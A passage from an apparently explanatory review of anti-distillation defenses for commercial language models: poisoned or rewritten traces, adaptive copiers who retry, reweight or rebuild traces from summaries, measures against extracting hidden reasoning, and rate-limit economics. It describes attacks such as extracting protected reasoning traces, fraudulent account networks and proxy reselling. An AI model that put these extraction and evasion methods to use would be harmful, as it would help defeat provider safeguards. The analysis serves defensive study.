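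Retrying wrong answers made little difference while the query budget stayed at 5,231, probably because retries don't increase the number of correct traces. If each call has a 70% chance of a correct answer, 5,231 calls produce about 3,660 correct traces whether the copier uses each call on a different prompt or uses some for retries. Retries only reduce the number of wrong traces and different questions.

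A larger query budget helped the attacker much more. With up to two retries at a time for each prompt, student accuracy rose as the budget grew from one to four times the number of prompts. At the three mildest defense strengths, a budget of twice the number of prompts made students almost as accurate as those trained on ordinary samples. At the strongest setting tested, where teacher accuracy was well below 70%, extra calls hardly helped because retries rarely produced a usable trace.

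Libon and colleagues then let the caller supply the response's first token. Starting every response with the same ordinary word raised student accuracy by about another five percentage points. With the larger query budgets, students recovered almost completely at all five strengths. A fixed first word makes the teacher's next tokens more predictable, which limits how much the defense can change the choice of tokens. DeepSeek's API lets callers supply the first token, but recent Claude models don't, so the same defense could protect one API much better than another.

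### How many tries does an honest user need?

A defender could object that a copier with twice as many calls as prompts has an unfair advantage. Libon and colleagues answer that the defense makes honest users send extra queries too. If 70% of answers are right and the user retries until one is, the average number of tries is

$$\frac{1}{0.7}\approx 1.43$$

They argue that a copier should get at least the same allowance, which they call the matched-utility budget. In this example, the allowance for 5,231 prompts would be about 7,470 calls.

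The average is higher if some questions are harder than others. Suppose the teacher answers half the questions correctly 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. Its accuracy is still 70%, but the average number of tries is now

$$\frac12\left(\frac{1}{0.95}+\frac{1}{0.45}\right)\approx 1.64$$

In the experiment, Libon and colleagues estimated the average from prompts that the teacher solved within 16 attempts. These made up over 90% of prompts at the five main defense strengths, and including the rest would have made the budget larger. With this budget, students recovered almost completely at the stronger settings. A provider therefore can't simply strengthen the defense, because lower teacher accuracy also justifies a larger budget for the copier.

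The argument assumes that users and copiers can both recognize a wrong answer. GSM8K comes with an answer key, and the copier in these experiments used it to decide which prompts to retry. A customer with an answer key would not need the API. The comparison is fairer for programming, where both can run the code to see whether it works. For legal questions, perhaps neither can tell when an answer is right and they can stop retrying.

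### Giving useful traces more weight

A copier can also learn more from the same traces without sending any further queries. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues treat copying as a game in which the provider moves first and the copier responds:

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\;\max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\;\mathbb E\,[v(x,y)]$$

Here $v(x,y)$ is the value to the student of training on trace $y$ for prompt $x$. The provider chooses $\pi_{\text{rel}}$, the distribution of traces that the API releases. The copier chooses $\pi_{\text{eff}}$, the distribution that the student effectively learns from after the copier drops some traces and gives others more weight.

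Both players face a limit, measured by the average KL divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{rel}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\varepsilon,\qquad \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{eff}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{rel}})\le\rho$$

The first limit keeps the released traces close to those of the undefended teacher, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so they stay useful to customers. The second restricts how selective the copier can be. At $\rho=0$ the copier is passive and gives every trace equal weight.

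For a given set of released traces, the copier's best response is to weight each trace in proportion to $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ is the trace's value and $\eta$ sets how strongly to favor valuable traces. If three traces have values of 2, 0 and −2, $\eta=0.5$ gives them 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight.

To estimate a trace's value, the copier calculates how much a small training step on it would reduce the student's loss on some trusted examples. Antidistillation sampling uses nearly the same calculation to find tokens that would harm the student's training. But the provider has to run it in advance on a proxy student, while the copier can run it on the real student and update it throughout training.

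### A cheaper defense

The provider's best response has the same form with the sign reversed, so it makes traces less likely the more valuable they are. If the provider measures value with gradients, the result is essentially antidistillation sampling. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, which is how much more probable a trace is under the teacher than under a proxy student. This leads to a defense called product-of-experts:

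$$\pi_{\text{rel}}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\gamma}\;\pi_{\text{proxy}}^{\,\gamma}$$

The provider applies this formula to each token, which requires one forward pass through the proxy instead of the two that antidistillation sampling requires.

Take the earlier example of three possible next words, with $\gamma=0.65$:

| Next word | Teacher | Proxy | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
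| Well | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| So | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The teacher's output is now somewhat more like the weaker model's. A nonsense word that is very unlikely under both models stays very unlikely, which helps keep the text readable.

Product-of-experts steers the teacher away from text to which it assigns a much higher probability than the proxy does, on the assumption that students learn best from such text. This is almost the opposite of DOGe's reasoning, which assumes that students learn poorly from text that small models rate as improbable.

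### What reweighting recovered

Allouah and colleagues tested both defenses with the teacher, proxy and student models from the original antidistillation sampling study. The table gives accuracies in percent and the time needed to generate the traces, relative to an undefended teacher:

| Test and defense | Teacher | Passive student | Reweighting student | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1.00 |
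| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.93 |
| GSM8K, product-of-experts | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.64 |
| MATH, none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.00 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.85 |
| MATH, product-of-experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.33 |

Reweighting raised student accuracy against antidistillation sampling by about 50% in relative terms on both tests. On GSM8K, the defense lowered accuracy by 23 points for the passive student, but by only about five for the reweighting student and the teacher.

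On GSM8K, product-of-experts looked weaker than antidistillation sampling against passive students and slightly stronger against reweighting ones, though the second difference is within the margin of error. It is more clearly better on speed and readability. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, gave high scores for checkable reasoning to more of the product-of-experts traces. A human rater who scored 30 traces without knowing their source mostly agreed with the judge.

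Product-of-experts is also easier to set up. When Allouah and colleagues switched to a smaller proxy and kept the old settings, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21% under antidistillation sampling and to 78% under product-of-experts. Lowering the strength of antidistillation sampling made it usable again, but the reweighting student then reached 51.7% accuracy.

The method requires trusted examples of the target task, and some of the student's gain might come from those. But reweighting made almost no difference with an undefended teacher, so it probably helps mainly by steering the student away from bad traces.

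Simple filtering helped less than reweighting. Allouah and colleagues discarded traces that contained an unexpected script or more than eight repeats of a token in a row. This raised the passive student's GSM8K accuracy under antidistillation sampling by only 2.6 points, to about 35%, while reweighting without a filter reached 51%. Libon and colleagues gained much more by deleting repetitions within traces. The two studies used different settings, but one likely reason for the difference is that discarding a whole trace also removes the good reasoning that came before the nonsense.

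These results are a lower bound on what a copier could recover, since the copier here sent no new queries and rewrote nothing.

### Training further with reinforcement learning

A company that copies a model will probably keep training the copy. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the damage from antidistillation sampling persists after reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach the right answer.

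Poisoned outputs probably won't work against an attacker who adapts. A student that has learned to write nonsense will seldom reach a correct answer that way, so reinforcement learning should weaken the habit. The attacker also doesn't need the traces to make the student reliable. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation mainly increases the number of problems a student can solve at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning then makes those occasional successes more frequent.

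In their main experiment, the teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and the student 0.5 billion. Low, mild and high levels of poisoning reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. They later ran the low and mild levels with a three-billion-parameter Llama student and a larger teacher. The table shows average student accuracy on three sets of math problems, in percent, before and after reinforcement learning (RL):

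| Traces used for distillation | Small student, before RL | Small student, after RL | Llama student, before RL | Llama student, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Undefended | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Low poison | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Mild poison | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| High poison | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

The effects of low and mild poisoning on the small student were clear before reinforcement learning and gone afterward. Only the highest level left a lasting gap, and it made the teacher too inaccurate for any customer to accept.

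But in this experiment, the small student gained little even from undefended traces, so the defense had little to prevent. The student reached 40.3% with reinforcement learning alone, and distilling from undefended traces first added only 0.3 points. Minerva Math, one of the three problem sets, is more informative because the traces helped more there. Distilling from undefended traces first raised the score from 36.9% with reinforcement learning alone to 39.4%, and low and mild poisoning reduced it only to 39.3% and 39.2%.

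The Llama results suggest the opposite. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, adding undefended traces raised the student's score by 3.6 points, while adding poisoned traces lowered it by two to three points. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may simply have had a worse teacher, but they accept that antidistillation sampling can work in some cases. They also didn't clean the poisoned traces before training on them, and doing so might have narrowed the gap. Reinforcement learning can evidently remove the effects of poisoning, but these two experiments don't show that it usually does.

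### Defenses that anticipate adaptation

Some defenders have tried to block particular ways attackers adapt. Like MAD, the classifier defense by Ullah and Khojasteh always gives the same input the same altered scores, so repeating a query doesn't help. But when the alteration makes the top label wrong, it is wrong every time. A language-model provider could return a fixed response to each prompt, but then honest users couldn't get a different response by retrying, and a copier could still get one by rewording the question.

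*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a defense against copiers who spread their queries over many accounts. The defense leaves the output probabilities unchanged for each user but correlates the random choices behind similar prompts across accounts. If a thousand accounts ask much the same question, they get related responses instead of independent ones, so the copier learns less from the extra queries. The defense does not degrade individual responses, so it does little to stop a copier who sends many different prompts once each. The paper leaves its performance against more advanced copiers to future work.

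Deleted reasoning is harder to repair than inserted nonsense. Hartman and colleagues tested a copier who asks each question several times and keeps the longest response. Against antidistillation sampling, the copier also filtered out repetition, and the student clearly improved. Against their own defense, which deletes influential sentences, asking repeatedly didn't help and sometimes made the student worse. But asking again is a weak response to that defense, because the provider deletes sentences from every new trace. A copier could try having another model fill in the gaps.

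Ma and colleagues found that paraphrasing their rewritten traces lowered student accuracy even further. Allouah and colleagues later examined the public set of rewritten GSM8K traces and found a likely reason. The median length had fallen from 240 words to two, and 72% of the traces had five words or fewer, so paraphrasing couldn't restore the missing reasoning. Much of this defense's robustness on GSM8K may therefore come from withholding the reasoning, which a provider could do without rewriting.

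### Is it enough to raise the copier's costs?

A defense can be worth using even if a determined copier can beat it. Ngo and Chattopadhyay argue this about their defense, which pushes the teacher to answer suspected copiers in unusual writing styles. They call it a low-cost deterrent. It adds little to the provider's computing costs, while the copier has to pay for queries, and perhaps for training a student, before discovering the problem. A copier could limit that loss by testing a small batch of responses first.

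They also tested two ways of undoing the styles. An older paraphrasing program, which rewords and reorders sentences, left the students' accuracy low, but a general-purpose language model with 14 billion parameters turned the traces back into good training data. After rewriting, traces in some of the most disruptive styles were better training data than traces in the other styles, probably because they were longer and more detailed.

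That rewriting model was larger than the 12-billion-parameter teacher, so a copier who had it would have less reason to copy the teacher. Someone copying a leading commercial model would have to use a weaker rewriter, and the experiment doesn't show whether that would be enough. The cleaning that Libon and colleagues tested doesn't have this problem, since deleting repetitions needs no model.

The deterrent also depends on identifying most of the copier's queries. In a simulation by Ngo and Chattopadhyay, altering up to half of the training responses left students about as accurate as altering none. The damage was pronounced only when at least three-quarters were altered.

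How much a defense raises the copier's costs therefore depends on which countermeasure works against it. Deleting repetitions costs almost nothing. Doubling the number of queries doubles the API bill and may make the copier easier to detect. Reinforcement learning is expensive, but it adds no cost for a copier who already planned to use it.

Defenders can also point out that the three main studies tested antidistillation sampling only on mathematics, with students of at most three billion parameters. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Mathematics suits an adaptive copier unusually well, because the copier can use an answer key to decide which responses to retry and which attempts to reinforce. Programming allows similar checks, but on the many tasks that don't, a copier would have to rely more on cleaning and reweighting.

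Libon and colleagues recommend testing each defense against several threat models, including one that matches the provider's own API. They suggest basing the budgets on what a copier could afford compared with the next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch. They warn that without such tests, a defense can be worse than none, because a provider that believes it is protected may stop looking for a better one.

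## Does hiding or summarizing a model's reasoning protect it?

Trace rewriting is meant to keep reasoning readable for customers while making it poor training data for student models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the blunter, more common method of withholding the trace. Their APIs return the final answer and a summary of the reasoning.

### What customers see

OpenAI calls the hidden trace "protected reasoning" in its September 2026 account of an attempted copying campaign. It published a longer report, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, in November. A Japanese news article about that report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), confirms that users see only a summary of the reasoning.

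Anthropic does much the same. Its documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, says the API for Claude 4 models "returns a summary of Claude's full thinking process" and gives preventing misuse as a reason. Javaheri and colleagues also received summaries from Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. In their tests, Claude's summaries were the most concise and GPT-5 mini's were the most verbose.

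A model often needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs also return the full trace in a form the customer can't read. The customer's program sends it back with the next message.

There are reasons to hide traces besides preventing copying. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) notes that the traces of open models can be long and confusing, and considers this probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see. Summaries also reportedly keep models from leaking sensitive details, such as memorized passwords.

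For a short problem, the visible text may contain nearly everything useful. One question in Javaheri and colleagues' data asks in how many orders someone can eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas, one piece a day. GPT-5 mini's final answer gives the formula and the result:

$$\frac{7!}{3!\,2!\,2!}=210$$

It then checks the result by choosing days for the apples (35 ways) and then for the oranges (6 ways). The summary repeats both calculations. A student model could learn the whole method without seeing the hidden trace.

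A copier can also ask the model to explain its answers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind answers that were already complete. An explanation written this way is new and may differ from the hidden trace, but a student model can still train on it.

### Rebuilding a trace from its summary

Javaheri and colleagues tested whether a copier could turn summaries back into useful training data. For the baker problem in the section on rewriting, a summary might read "Find the number of rolls baked, then subtract the 30 sold to get 18." A weak model can fill in 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 30 = 18, because the summary contains the plan and the result. The rebuilt trace has to train the student well, but it doesn't have to match the hidden one.

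The first experiment used an open teacher, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, so that rebuilt traces could be compared with the originals. A smaller Qwen model summarized the teacher's solutions to about 8,000 math questions, keeping the key results but not the full derivations. A Llama model with three billion parameters then expanded the summaries into worked solutions. An earlier attack needed a model specially trained for this step, but here an ordinary chat model was enough.

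The student was the base version of the same small Llama model. After distillation, it went through reinforcement learning (RL) on the same questions. Javaheri and colleagues then repeated both steps with harder questions. The table shows the student's accuracy in percent:

| Stage | Training data | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After distillation | Full traces | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
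| After distillation | Rebuilt traces | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| After RL | No traces | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| After RL | Full traces | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| After RL | Rebuilt traces | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| After second round of both | Full traces | 48.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 |
| After second round of both | Rebuilt traces | 49.0 | 23.5 | 20.6 |

On the two harder tests, Minerva Math and MATH-500, the student trained on rebuilt traces did clearly worse after distillation alone, but reinforcement learning removed the difference. Both students then averaged between 21% and 22%, compared with about 16% for a student trained by reinforcement learning without any traces. Javaheri and colleagues emphasize these tests because a copier would mostly want help with problems the student can't yet solve.

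On GSM8K, however, the student trained on rebuilt traces scored 12 points lower than the one trained on full traces, and four points lower than one that had skipped distillation. The second round closed that gap, but gaps of 2.6 and 1.8 points opened on the harder tests. MATH-500 has only 500 problems, so a difference of about two points there could easily be due to chance.

Two control experiments help explain the result. Training on solutions that the small Llama model wrote without seeing the summaries brought no gain on hard problems after reinforcement learning, so the useful information came from the teacher. Training directly on the summaries, without expanding them, also brought essentially no lasting gain. A student model seems to need the reasoning steps written out, though another model can fill them in.

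### The same test on commercial models

Researchers extracted hidden reasoning traces from commercial models in 2026, which let Javaheri and colleagues compare full and rebuilt traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The full traces were probably genuine, because the lengths of more than 99% of them matched the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported. After reinforcement learning, students trained on rebuilt traces again did about as well as those trained on full ones. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the team had only rebuilt traces.

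These comparisons may reflect the student's small size more than the effect of the summaries. After reinforcement learning, the student averaged 20.7% on the two harder tests when trained on Claude's full traces and 19.6% when trained on GPT-5 mini's. Full traces from the open Qwen teacher had produced 21.5%. If a student with three billion parameters learns no more from Claude than from the much weaker Qwen model, it may be too small to benefit from whatever the summaries leave out.

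Javaheri and colleagues did check that the student could still improve. The second round of training raised its scores, and full traces from Claude at its highest reasoning effort helped slightly more, at about 2.6 times the API cost. But the gains were small enough for details of the training setup to matter. For the student trained on Claude's full traces, starting the response with a marker that opens its reasoning raised the average over all three tests from 26.3% to 29.1%. This 2.8-point gain is more than half of the 4.8-point advantage that full traces had over reinforcement learning alone.

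The result also depends on one student model. Qwen2.5 students performed the same with full traces, rebuilt traces or no distillation, so their results can't show whether summaries protect against distillation. Javaheri and colleagues also tried students from the Gemma and Falcon families, but these performed too poorly for a useful test.

### Evidence that full traces teach more

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion with much stronger models. According to 日本時事新聞, the teacher was an "Astra-class" model that worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student on the summaries that users see and another on the full traces, then gave both light reinforcement learning. It tested them on SEC-bench Pro, a security benchmark, and on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. With the largest reasoning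 allowance, about 520,000 weighted tokens, the scores in percent were:

| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before RL | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After RL | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before RL | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After RL | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 points to 7.8 but widened it on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8. OpenAI concludes that protecting the exact trace limits how much capability a copier can transfer, including skills beyond the original tasks.

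Full traces lost their advantage when the students had less room to reason. With about 16,000 tokens on ExploitBench, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. The second student may have learned to reason at length and run out of tokens before finishing. A copier who wants the strongest model would use the larger allowance, so the comparison at that allowance matters more. The reported scores don't include an undistilled baseline, so they don't show how much the first student learned from the summaries.

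Anthropic ran a similar comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks drawn from real software projects. A student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summarized traces scored 71.8%, 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

*Compress-Distill* (June 2026) also found that students learned best from full traces, but those trained on compressed traces reached up to 96% of that accuracy. How much accuracy a student loses evidently depends on what the shorter version leaves out.

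### Do these results disagree?

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer. The last row of this table divides the score of the student trained on summaries or rebuilt traces by the score of the one trained on full traces:

| | Javaheri and colleagues, open teacher | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Traces rebuilt from summaries | Summaries | Summarized traces |
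| Tasks | Short math problems | Programming and security | Programming |
| RL after distillation | A full round | Light | Not reported |
| Relative score | 101% on the harder tests, 75% on GSM8K | 73% and 80% | 89% |

These percentages overstate how much the student learned from the summaries, because they include what it could do without them. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning without any traces reached 75% of the score achieved with full traces on the harder tests.

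The most important difference, in the first row, is what the student trained on. OpenAI's student trained on the summaries themselves, and Anthropic's apparently did too. When Javaheri and colleagues trained a student this way, it also did worse than with full traces, so the results agree on that comparison. The companies' figures show how much a copier loses by training on unchanged summaries instead of full traces. A copier who has another model expand the summaries first might lose less.

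This is less certain to work on long tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces for the math questions had a median length of only 175 tokens, so a summary could easily include every step. A security task that takes hundreds of thousands of tokens probably involves many failed attempts and changes of approach. A summary has to leave most of these out, and a weak model would have to invent them.

Javaheri and colleagues nevertheless expect their attack to work on such tasks. A coding agent carries out a task through many small actions, and the visible outputs it produces along the way can help a copier reconstruct what happened. However, their experiments covered only mathematics. To settle the question, someone would have to rebuild traces from a leading model's summaries of long programming tasks and test them on a capable student model.

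The amount of reinforcement learning could matter too. OpenAI used only a little, and a company building a competitive model would use far more. More training might close the remaining gap, as it did on hard math problems, or widen it, as on ExploitBench. Javaheri and colleagues note that Anthropic's published August 2026 evaluation measured students immediately after distillation. If Anthropic's October comparison did the same, reinforcement learning might have changed the result.

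Copiers seem to consider full reasoning traces worth some effort to obtain. In September, OpenAI described a campaign to get them that, according to 日本時事新聞, involved 16,000 requests, including failed ones, from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25 alone. This is only indirect evidence that full traces are more useful than summaries, since the operators may not have tested whether summaries would work equally well.

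### Making hidden traces harder to extract

If full reasoning traces are more valuable, a provider has to prevent them from leaking as well as hide them. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced stronger protection in the fall of 2026.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same estimate as a ratio, with the number of extracted reasoning tokens now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

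许 describes the measures behind this estimate. API accounts created after August 31, 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older Claude models can no longer read newer models' reasoning, and only the organization that made a request can use Sonnet 5.5's reasoning for that request. Anthropic also added a two-stage classifier that looks for extraction attempts and blocks them. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits.

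OpenAI takes similar measures. It trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Classifiers check the input and the output, including the values a model passes to outside tools, where reasoning could leak without appearing in the answer. With GPT-6.2, the API also ties protected reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it.

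OpenAI tested these defenses with six attacking models, which could see only what an outside user sees and changed their approach in response to the target's replies. 日本時事新聞 gives the average success rates:

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original defenses | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from earlier questions | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

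O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports the same fall from 54.0% to 0.2%. The two columns differ in both model and defenses, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the fall. OpenAI has begun adding some of the new defenses to GPT-6 Astra.

If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 500 attempts per trace at a 0.2% success rate and about 110 at 0.9%. DeepSeek trained its small reasoning models on about 800,000 samples. Collecting that many traces at the higher rate would take nearly 90 million attempts, which few attackers could make without being noticed.

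Attempts are seldom independent, though. An average of 0.2% could mean that every method works once in 500 tries, or that one method in 500 works every time. The second case would be much worse for OpenAI, because a copier who found the working method could keep using it until OpenAI noticed. We therefore can't work out from the average how many traces a persistent copier would eventually collect.

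Anthropic's estimate has a different weakness. It includes only the extraction that Anthropic detects, so it would leave out copiers who found a method that the company's systems don't recognize. But it is more realistic than a laboratory test because it concerns extraction by actual copiers.

### What the protection leaves out

The new measures don't cover every way of reaching the models. 日本時事新聞 notes that Anthropic's estimate applies to its own infrastructure, but customers can also use Claude through other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic reported in February that copiers were using networks of accounts to spread requests across such platforms. In September, Javaheri and colleagues found that one platform lacked protection against their extraction method. They told the companies concerned before submitting their paper.

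Older models and accounts also have less protection. The restriction on editing conversations applies only to API accounts created since the end of August. 许 lists Sonnet 5.5 and the Opus 5 and Fable 5 series among the models with the new classifier, but not Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Traces from an older model are less valuable than those from the newest one, but they may still teach a weaker student a great deal.

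Protecting the trace also does not stop a copier from using Claude to grade a student model's answers during reinforcement learning, because the copier needs only the grades, which are part of the ordinary output. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude this way.

A provider could reveal less by making summaries vaguer or removing them. But customers would then find it harder to see what the model is doing, which O'Shei already considers a serious drawback of hiding traces, and the final answer could still contain a worked solution. For dangerous subjects, a provider can refuse to answer. Javaheri and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions reportedly foiled a rival's attempt to copy its skills. They consider refusal a reasonable trade-off in cybersecurity, but a provider can't refuse most of the programming and mathematics work that its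 customers pay for.

Even hiding the reasoning perfectly would protect only the difference between what a student model learns from the full trace and what it learns from the visible output. In Anthropic's comparison, that difference was 8.6 points, and the student trained on summarized traces still solved 71.8% of the programming tasks.

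## Can rate limits, query budgets and prices make copying too expensive?

Visible output may be worth copying even when the reasoning stays hidden, so a provider can try to limit how much of it any one customer collects. A rate limit caps the requests or tokens an account can use per minute, and a quota caps the total over a day or a month. In a common design, each account has an allowance that refills at a steady rate. Each request uses some of it, and when it runs out, the API refuses further requests until more has accumulated.

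Rate limits loose enough for business customers hardly slow a copier. At 50 requests a minute, one account can make 72,000 requests a day. It could collect 800,000 samples, the number DeepSeek used to train its small reasoning models, in about 11 days.

### How much did each account take?

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. If each account lasted a month, it averaged about 22 exchanges a day. A programmer can exceed that with a single task, because a coding agent sends a new request each time it reads a file or runs a command. A limit low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would stop many ordinary customers too.

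The average hides large differences. Moonshot made 3.4 million of the exchanges with "hundreds" of accounts, which means at least 3,400 each. Newer figures, from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), vary even more:

| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
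| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

A cap of 100 exchanges a day would have forced Alibaba to use about 30,000 accounts at its peak. It would have made little difference to Xiaomi or Moonshot, whose accounts were already less active than those of many real customers.

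### How much data does a copier need?

Some useful datasets are very small. In 2025, a Stanford-led project called s1 fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, and the model's score on AIME 2024 roughly doubled. Collecting 1,000 traces at 670 exchanges per account would take two accounts.

Collecting DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would take about 1,200 accounts. About 600,000 of those samples were reasoning traces and the rest covered other tasks, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). The paper assumes an average of 750 tokens per sample, or 0.6 billion tokens in total. The research group Epoch AI put the total at 6.4 billion, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a 2026 report by the think tank Center for a New American Security. That is 8,000 tokens per sample, which seems more realistic for long reasoning traces.

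The number of prompts in fine-tuning datasets hasn't grown much since then. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, estimates it is on the order of a million and says finding good prompts is often the hardest part. The largest datasets belong to developers who distill their own models. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes small models trained on 1.7 trillion tokens using a larger model's logits, which commercial APIs don't provide.

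The campaigns against Claude collected far more data than a typical fine-tuning dataset contains. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and agentic tasks with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Halving a campaign's data might therefore reduce the copier's gains only slightly.

### What does the data cost?

A copier will give up only if copying costs more than the next-best route to the same capability. The condition for deterrence is

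$$nq+ma+t>b$$

Here the copier makes $n$ queries at a price of $q$ each, uses $m$ accounts that cost $a$ each, and spends $t$ on training the student. The next-best route costs $b$. If the provider cuts off every account after $L$ queries, the copier needs $n/L$ accounts, and the condition becomes

$$n\left(q+\frac{a}{L}\right)+t>b$$

A limit acts like a surcharge of $a/L$ on each query, where $a$ is the cost of setting up a fraudulent account and $L$ is the number of queries it lasts for. If an account costs $5 to set up and lasts for 670 queries, the surcharge is less than one cent.

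The price $q$ depends on the number of tokens. The newsletter Interconnects, in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the February campaigns. Thuan (2026), a blogger, gives Claude's price as $5 to $15 per million tokens, depending on the model. Together these figures imply 5 to 38 cents per exchange. The table applies the same prices to several datasets, assuming 8,000 tokens for each of the 1,000 traces:

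| Data | Tokens | Cost at $5–15 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reasoning traces | 8 million | $40–120 |
| DeepSeek's 800,000 samples | 6.4 billion | $32,000–96,000 |
| Fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model | 20 billion | $100,000–300,000 |
| February campaigns, 16 million exchanges | 160–400 billion | $0.8–6 million |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026, 151 million exchanges | 1.5–3.8 trillion | $8–57 million |

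These are rough estimates. Providers usually charge less for input than for output and discount repeated context, so agentic work may cost less than an estimate based on a single price. Thuan's own total for the February campaigns was only $80,000 to $240,000, but that implies 1,000 tokens per exchange, which is very low for programming tasks that resend long conversations.

Published post-training costs vary too much to give a single threshold. DeepSeek reported that turning its base model into R1 took about $294,000 of processor time, less than the low estimate for the February campaigns, but this figure excludes salaries and the cost of the base model. The Center for a New American Security says that measuring distillation's contribution would require training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites Epoch AI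 data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. A few million dollars for data is small by comparison, though it buys only part of what that research produced. Lambert describes fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs as the start of a long process that still requires more data, filtering and extensive reinforcement learning.

Money may not be the main constraint either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* says that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in a year than MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Interconnects argues that Chinese companies have more money for research computing than chips to spend it on, so an API is one of their few ways to get more computation. Such a company may have no other way to get more at a reasonable price, and a moderately higher API price won't deter it.

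Prices matter more when a copier needs the teacher throughout training. A company that uses a commercial model to grade 16 attempts at each of 100,000 problems, and goes through the problems ten times, needs 16 million grades, as many exchanges as all the February campaigns combined. Lambert doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest models this way, partly because they couldn't afford to, and notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher for fine-tuning. Copiers may therefore respond to a high price on the newest model by switching to an older model or an open one, which would protect the newest model without necessarily slowing the provider's competitors.

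A copier may not pay the list price. Anthropic says proxy services, which resell access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it, use stolen credit cards and API keys. Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers as training data. MiniMax used a shell company to run a proxy service for Anthropic and OpenAI models, apparently to collect conversations from the service's users. If those users pay enough for access, the training data costs MiniMax nothing.

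### Making callers solve puzzles

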